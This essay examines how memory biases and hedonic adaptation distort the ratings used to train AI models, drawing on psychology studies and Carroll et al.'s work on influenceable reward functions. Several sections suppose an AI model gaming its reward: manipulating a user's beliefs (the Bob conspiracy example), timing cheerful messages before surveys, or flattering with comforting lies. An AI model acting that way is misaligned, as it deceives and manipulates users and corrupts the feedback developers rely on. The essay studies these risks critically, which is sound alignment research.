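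People do not seem to remember an experience as the sum of its moments. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (1993), Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 male students hold one hand in painfully cold water, at 14°C, for 60 seconds. In a separate trial, the students held the other hand in water at the same temperature for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed by about one degree. The warmer water was still unpleasant, but average discomfort fell by 2.65 points on a scale from 0 to 14.

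The researchers then asked the students which trial they would rather repeat. The longer one contained all the pain of the shorter one plus an extra half-minute, yet 22 of the 32 chose it. Among the 21 students whose discomfort had fallen by at least two points at the end, 17 chose it. Just over half of the 32 knew which trial had lasted longer, but knowing this had little to do with their choice.

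The students' choices fit the peak–end rule, under which people judge an episode by roughly the average of its most intense moment and its last one. They also show duration neglect, the tendency to give little weight to how long an episode lasted. *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes* (Fredrickson and Kahneman, 1993) found the same tendency with film clips. Viewers rated pleasant clips, such as penguins diving off a glacier, 50 out of 100 on average when the clips lasted about 37 seconds and 53 when they lasted three times as long, a difference that could be due to chance.

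If hindsight ratings followed the peak–end rule, they could repeat forecasters' mistake. The theme park lifted the user's mood by 8 points, an effect that halved every day, and the choir lifted it by 3 points, an effect that halved every 10 days. The table shows what she would report after 10 days if she followed the rule exactly.

| | Total lift over 10 days | Peak | End | Peak–end average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
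| Theme park | 11.5 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |
| Choir | 21.6 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |

The choir has done her almost twice as much good, but in hindsight she would rate the theme park higher. If she had overestimated how long the theme park's pleasure would last, she would have ranked the two the same way in advance. A developer who compared her forecast with her later rating would see that they agreed and might wrongly conclude that the forecast had been right.

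A policy could also learn to improve the memory without improving the experience. In a trial with 682 colonoscopy patients, doctors left the instrument in place for about a minute longer than necessary for half of them. The extra minute was uncomfortable but milder than what came before, and these patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant. They were also more likely to return for another one, which could protect their health. Armitage (2025) argues in *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* that doctors who do this without telling patients fail to respect their autonomy. An assistant that learned to send a cheerful message just before the developer's survey would raise the same objection, without the medical benefit.

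The peak–end rule is less reliable for ordinary life over longer periods. Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, pooled 174 samples and found a large peak–end effect, but the average feeling over the whole episode predicted people's judgements about as well. Scharbert, Utesch and colleagues (2025), in *If you were happy and you know it, clap your hands!*, used 131,575 reports that 1,889 people made during their daily lives. Peaks and endings still had too much influence on later judgements, but the size of this influence depended on whether the question was general or specific.

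*End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites evidence that the peak–end rule weakens somewhere between three and seven weeks after an event, when people start to rely more on general knowledge than on remembered details. A car buyer who answers after six months may therefore avoid the peak–end rule but rely instead on a belief that new cars make people happy, which could be the same belief that misled her when she bought the car.

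### Asking people as they go

Researchers can avoid most memory errors by repeatedly asking people how they feel as they go about their lives. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues did this with people whose kidneys had failed in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005). Participants carried a handheld computer for a week, and for most of them it beeped at a random time in every 90-minute period of the day. After each beep, they rated the mood they had been in just before it and answered about a dozen other questions.

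This takes far more effort than a survey. Of 254 eligible patients, 90 agreed to take part, and only 69 finished the study and answered at least 40% of the prompts. The researchers paid participants $30 or $50 each. At the higher rate, a developer would pay $25,000 to follow 500 users for one week, and would still have no reports from the other 25 weeks since the users got the advice. The reports also reflect a user's overall mood, which depends mostly on things other than the advice.

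Correcting memories with a fixed adjustment would be easier, but memory errors differ between people and between feelings. Riis and colleagues found that healthy people remembered their week as less pleasant than they had reported at the time, while hemodialysis patients remembered theirs quite accurately. In *Unraveling fatigue in hemodialysis patients*, however, patients remembered more fatigue than they had reported on average.

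A developer could instead ask better questions about the past. Kahneman and Sugden (2005) consider the day reconstruction method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and say how they felt in each. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin suggest asking separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average. A user could say how many days the choir had cheered her up and by how much, and the developer could multiply the two. Comparing the options on paper may also help. When people saw records of a long and a short cold-water trial together, they almost always chose the one with less pain.

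### When people make peace with bad advice

Even a perfect record of feelings can miss a serious harm. The dialysis patients studied by Riis and colleagues spent about three hours on a machine three times a week and had to follow a strict diet. Their average mood was 0.70 on a scale from −2 to 2, compared with 0.83 for healthy people, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An assistant that judged medical advice by patients' later mood might learn to treat kidney failure as a minor problem.

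Immune neglect leads people to overestimate how bad such outcomes will feel. Because people recover emotionally more than they expect, a later rating can also understate the harm. Suppose two people with the same knee injury ask an assistant whether to keep running. It tells one to run through the pain, and she can never again walk more than a short distance. It tells the other to rest, and she recovers. Both would otherwise rate their happiness at 7 out of 10. The first person's happiness drops by 3 points, and the gap between her rating and 7 then halves every two months.

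| Months later | Happiness after harmful advice | Happiness after harmless advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 | 5.50 | 7.00 |
| 6 | 6.63 | 7.00 |
| 12 | 6.95 | 7.00 |

If ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, a developer who asked only after a year would need more than 28,000 users per answer to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Asking repeatedly would work better, because the ratings would include the bad months and show an average loss of about 0.7 points for the year. But they would show almost no loss in the second year or later, although she still could not walk far.

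She might judge the advice more harshly if the developer asked about it instead of her mood. But people also come to like decisions they cannot reverse, as Gilbert and Ebert's photography students did. And according to *Time heals all wounds?* (Crawford and Marsh, 2023), the feeling attached to memories of bad events fades faster and further than the feeling attached to memories of good ones. People could therefore be most lenient, in hindsight, towards advice that did permanent damage.

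The best reply is to record outcomes as well as feelings. Outcomes such as whether someone can walk a mile, still has savings or has kept her job do not depend on how well she has adjusted. The developer then has to decide how much each outcome counts, for example by asking people what they would give up to change it.

*Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility* (Loewenstein and Ubel, 2008) describes a study of people with a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body. The patients imagined that they had 10 years to live and said how much of that time they would give up for normal bowel function. The median answer was 18 months, or 15%, although their moods were much like other people's.

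Even this answer may depend on when people give it. In *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), Smith, Sherriff and colleagues surveyed 195 current and former colostomy patients. The former patients, whose colostomies had been reversed, rated life with a colostomy as worse than current patients did. Former patients may have forgotten how well they coped, or current patients may have stopped noticing what they were missing. A developer can still conclude that permanent harm deserves a substantial penalty, but cannot determine the penalty's exact size from a survey.

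### An assistant that changes its own judge

People adapt to a bad knee without an assistant's help, but an assistant can also change what a user wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend the standard model of reinforcement learning to cover this. They write $\theta$ for everything about a person that affects her judgements, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action by the AI system can change both the world and the person's $\theta$. Most of the training goals they compare then have the form

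$$U = R_\theta(1) + R_\theta(2) + \cdots + R_\theta(H),$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $R_\theta(t)$ is the value that a person in state $\theta$ puts on what happens at step $t$. In ordinary reinforcement learning there is only one $R$. If people change, the developer has to choose which $\theta$ does the judging.

In one of their examples, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. He values this exposure at −100 at first, but at 100 once it has made him a believer. The table shows how the choice of judge affects the score for three steps of exposure.

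| Judge | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −100 | −100 | −100 | −300 |
| Bob as he is before each step | −100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 100 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

A hindsight rating uses the last row. A system trained on it would convert Bob even if it had only one step, because the rating comes from Bob after he has been converted. Carroll and colleagues call this carte blanche for influence. Repeated sampling instead judges each step as it happens, which makes conversion worthwhile only from the third step.

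Leaving the decision to the original Bob protects him here, but would trap him if he had started as a believer in conspiracy theories. The system would keep showing them to him, and would try to restore his belief if he began to doubt. Deferring to people's original preferences can also make them miserable. In another example, which Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served only his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

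We can't tell from the numbers alone whether Bob's first judgement is genuine and his later one is the product of manipulation. If the system instead persuaded a woman who dreads exercise to take it up, and she came to love it, her judgements could have exactly the same values as Bob's, but most people would trust her later ones. Carroll and colleagues conclude that which judgement to trust may depend on facts that the mathematics leaves out, so a developer who picks a moment for collecting ratings is also making a moral choice.

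Immediate ratings do not avoid the choice of whose judgment to use, because the user gives them just after the assistant has had a chance to influence her. Carroll and colleagues therefore liken standard RLHF to letting Bob, the user in their example, judge after he has been influenced. Hindsight simulation does not avoid the choice either, since someone still has to value the simulated outcome.

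Waiting longer to ask people how they feel can expose influence they come to resent, such as clickbait, which attracts readers at first but later makes them trust the website less. But it can also reward influence too slow to affect an immediate rating, such as gradually talking a user out of an ambition so that she is easier to satisfy. Some trials in which people used an assistant for several weeks found changes in what they want from AI, but nobody has shown that a model learned to cause such changes because they raised its ratings.

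Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible goals and find problems with all of them. The most cautious goal allows a system to act only if every version of the person it could produce would prefer the result to having no system. In Bob's case, the system would do nothing. This rule would also block much education and therapy, which people seek out because they want to change.

A looser version may be more practical. A developer could ask a user before she starts what changes she would welcome, collect ratings at several points, and withhold the reward for any large change she did not ask for. This would not catch every kind of manipulation, since her first answer may already reflect earlier influence. But it would prevent Bob's preferences after his conversion from overruling his original ones without anyone noticing.

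### What a wrong forecast is good for

Training on later feelings also ignores the pleasure of looking forward to something. Suppose the car buyer waits 60 days for delivery, and anticipation keeps her mood half a point higher each day, for a total of 30 points. The car itself then lifts her mood by 2 points, fading steadily to nothing over 90 days, for a total of 90. A quarter of the total benefit came before she drove the car, and she might have enjoyed the wait less if she had accurately forecast how the car would make her feel.

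Exaggerated forecasts of bad events have the opposite effect, because they cause needless dread. A developer can count both effects by measuring the user's feelings from the day they get the advice instead of the day of the outcome.

Overestimating future feelings may also motivate effort, as Morewedge and Buechel suggested in 2013. Carlson and colleagues observe that people put effort and resources into goals they expect to make them happy, and that they judge how much effort a goal deserves by how strong they expect the feeling to be.

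The exaggeration can help. Suppose passing an exam is worth 10 to a student, and revising raises her chance of passing by 30 percentage points. Revising is therefore worth 3 to her on average. The unpleasantness of revising is really 2 on the same scale, but tonight she expects it to be 4. If she accurately forecasts how passing will feel, she doesn't revise. If she expects passing to be worth 20, revising seems to be worth 6, so she revises and is better off on average.

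The exaggeration helps only because it cancels a second error, her overestimate of how hard revising will be. If she judged the difficulty correctly, an accurate forecast would be enough to make her revise, and a doubled one could lead her to work for things that are not worth the effort. An assistant that corrected her forecast but not the other error could do harm.

This is a reason to be careful about what an assistant tells users, but a weaker reason to train on their forecasts. A reward model can still learn from later reports that revising is usually worth it. The assistant can then encourage her by breaking the work into smaller pieces, without promising more joy than she will feel.

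### What mood leaves out

False praise, or a false promise that motivates someone, might never lower that person's later ratings. Suppose an assistant tells someone that her unpublished novel is brilliant, and she happily believes it for the rest of her life. However often a researcher asked about her mood, training on her answers would reward the lie. Many people would still want the truth, because they care about having written a good book as well as about feeling that they have.

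Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin accept that pleasure and pain are not all that matters. Their method applies only after a separate value judgement has established that experienced utility is a relevant standard for the outcome. Loewenstein and Ubel go further, arguing that the main problem with measuring welfare by happiness is that it omits things such as meaning and the ability to do things, even things a person never does. They conclude that no simple measure will work, and that people have to combine evidence about choices and feelings in a way that suits the case.

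A user's later feelings may be most of what matters when they ask an assistant for a film for the evening or a plan for the weekend. They matter less for advice about health, work or family, where the developer also has to decide whether a good feeling can make up for other failings. If honesty is worth 3 points and a comforting lie makes users 4 points happier, a reward that adds the two will give the lie a higher score. To prevent this, the developer can reject false answers first and use feelings only to rank the rest.

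Other people's interests are harder to include. Suppose a woman asks an AI model whether to stop caring for her ill father and move abroad. A year later she may feel much better, and he may be alone. Her ratings cover only her own life, and her father never agreed to provide any.
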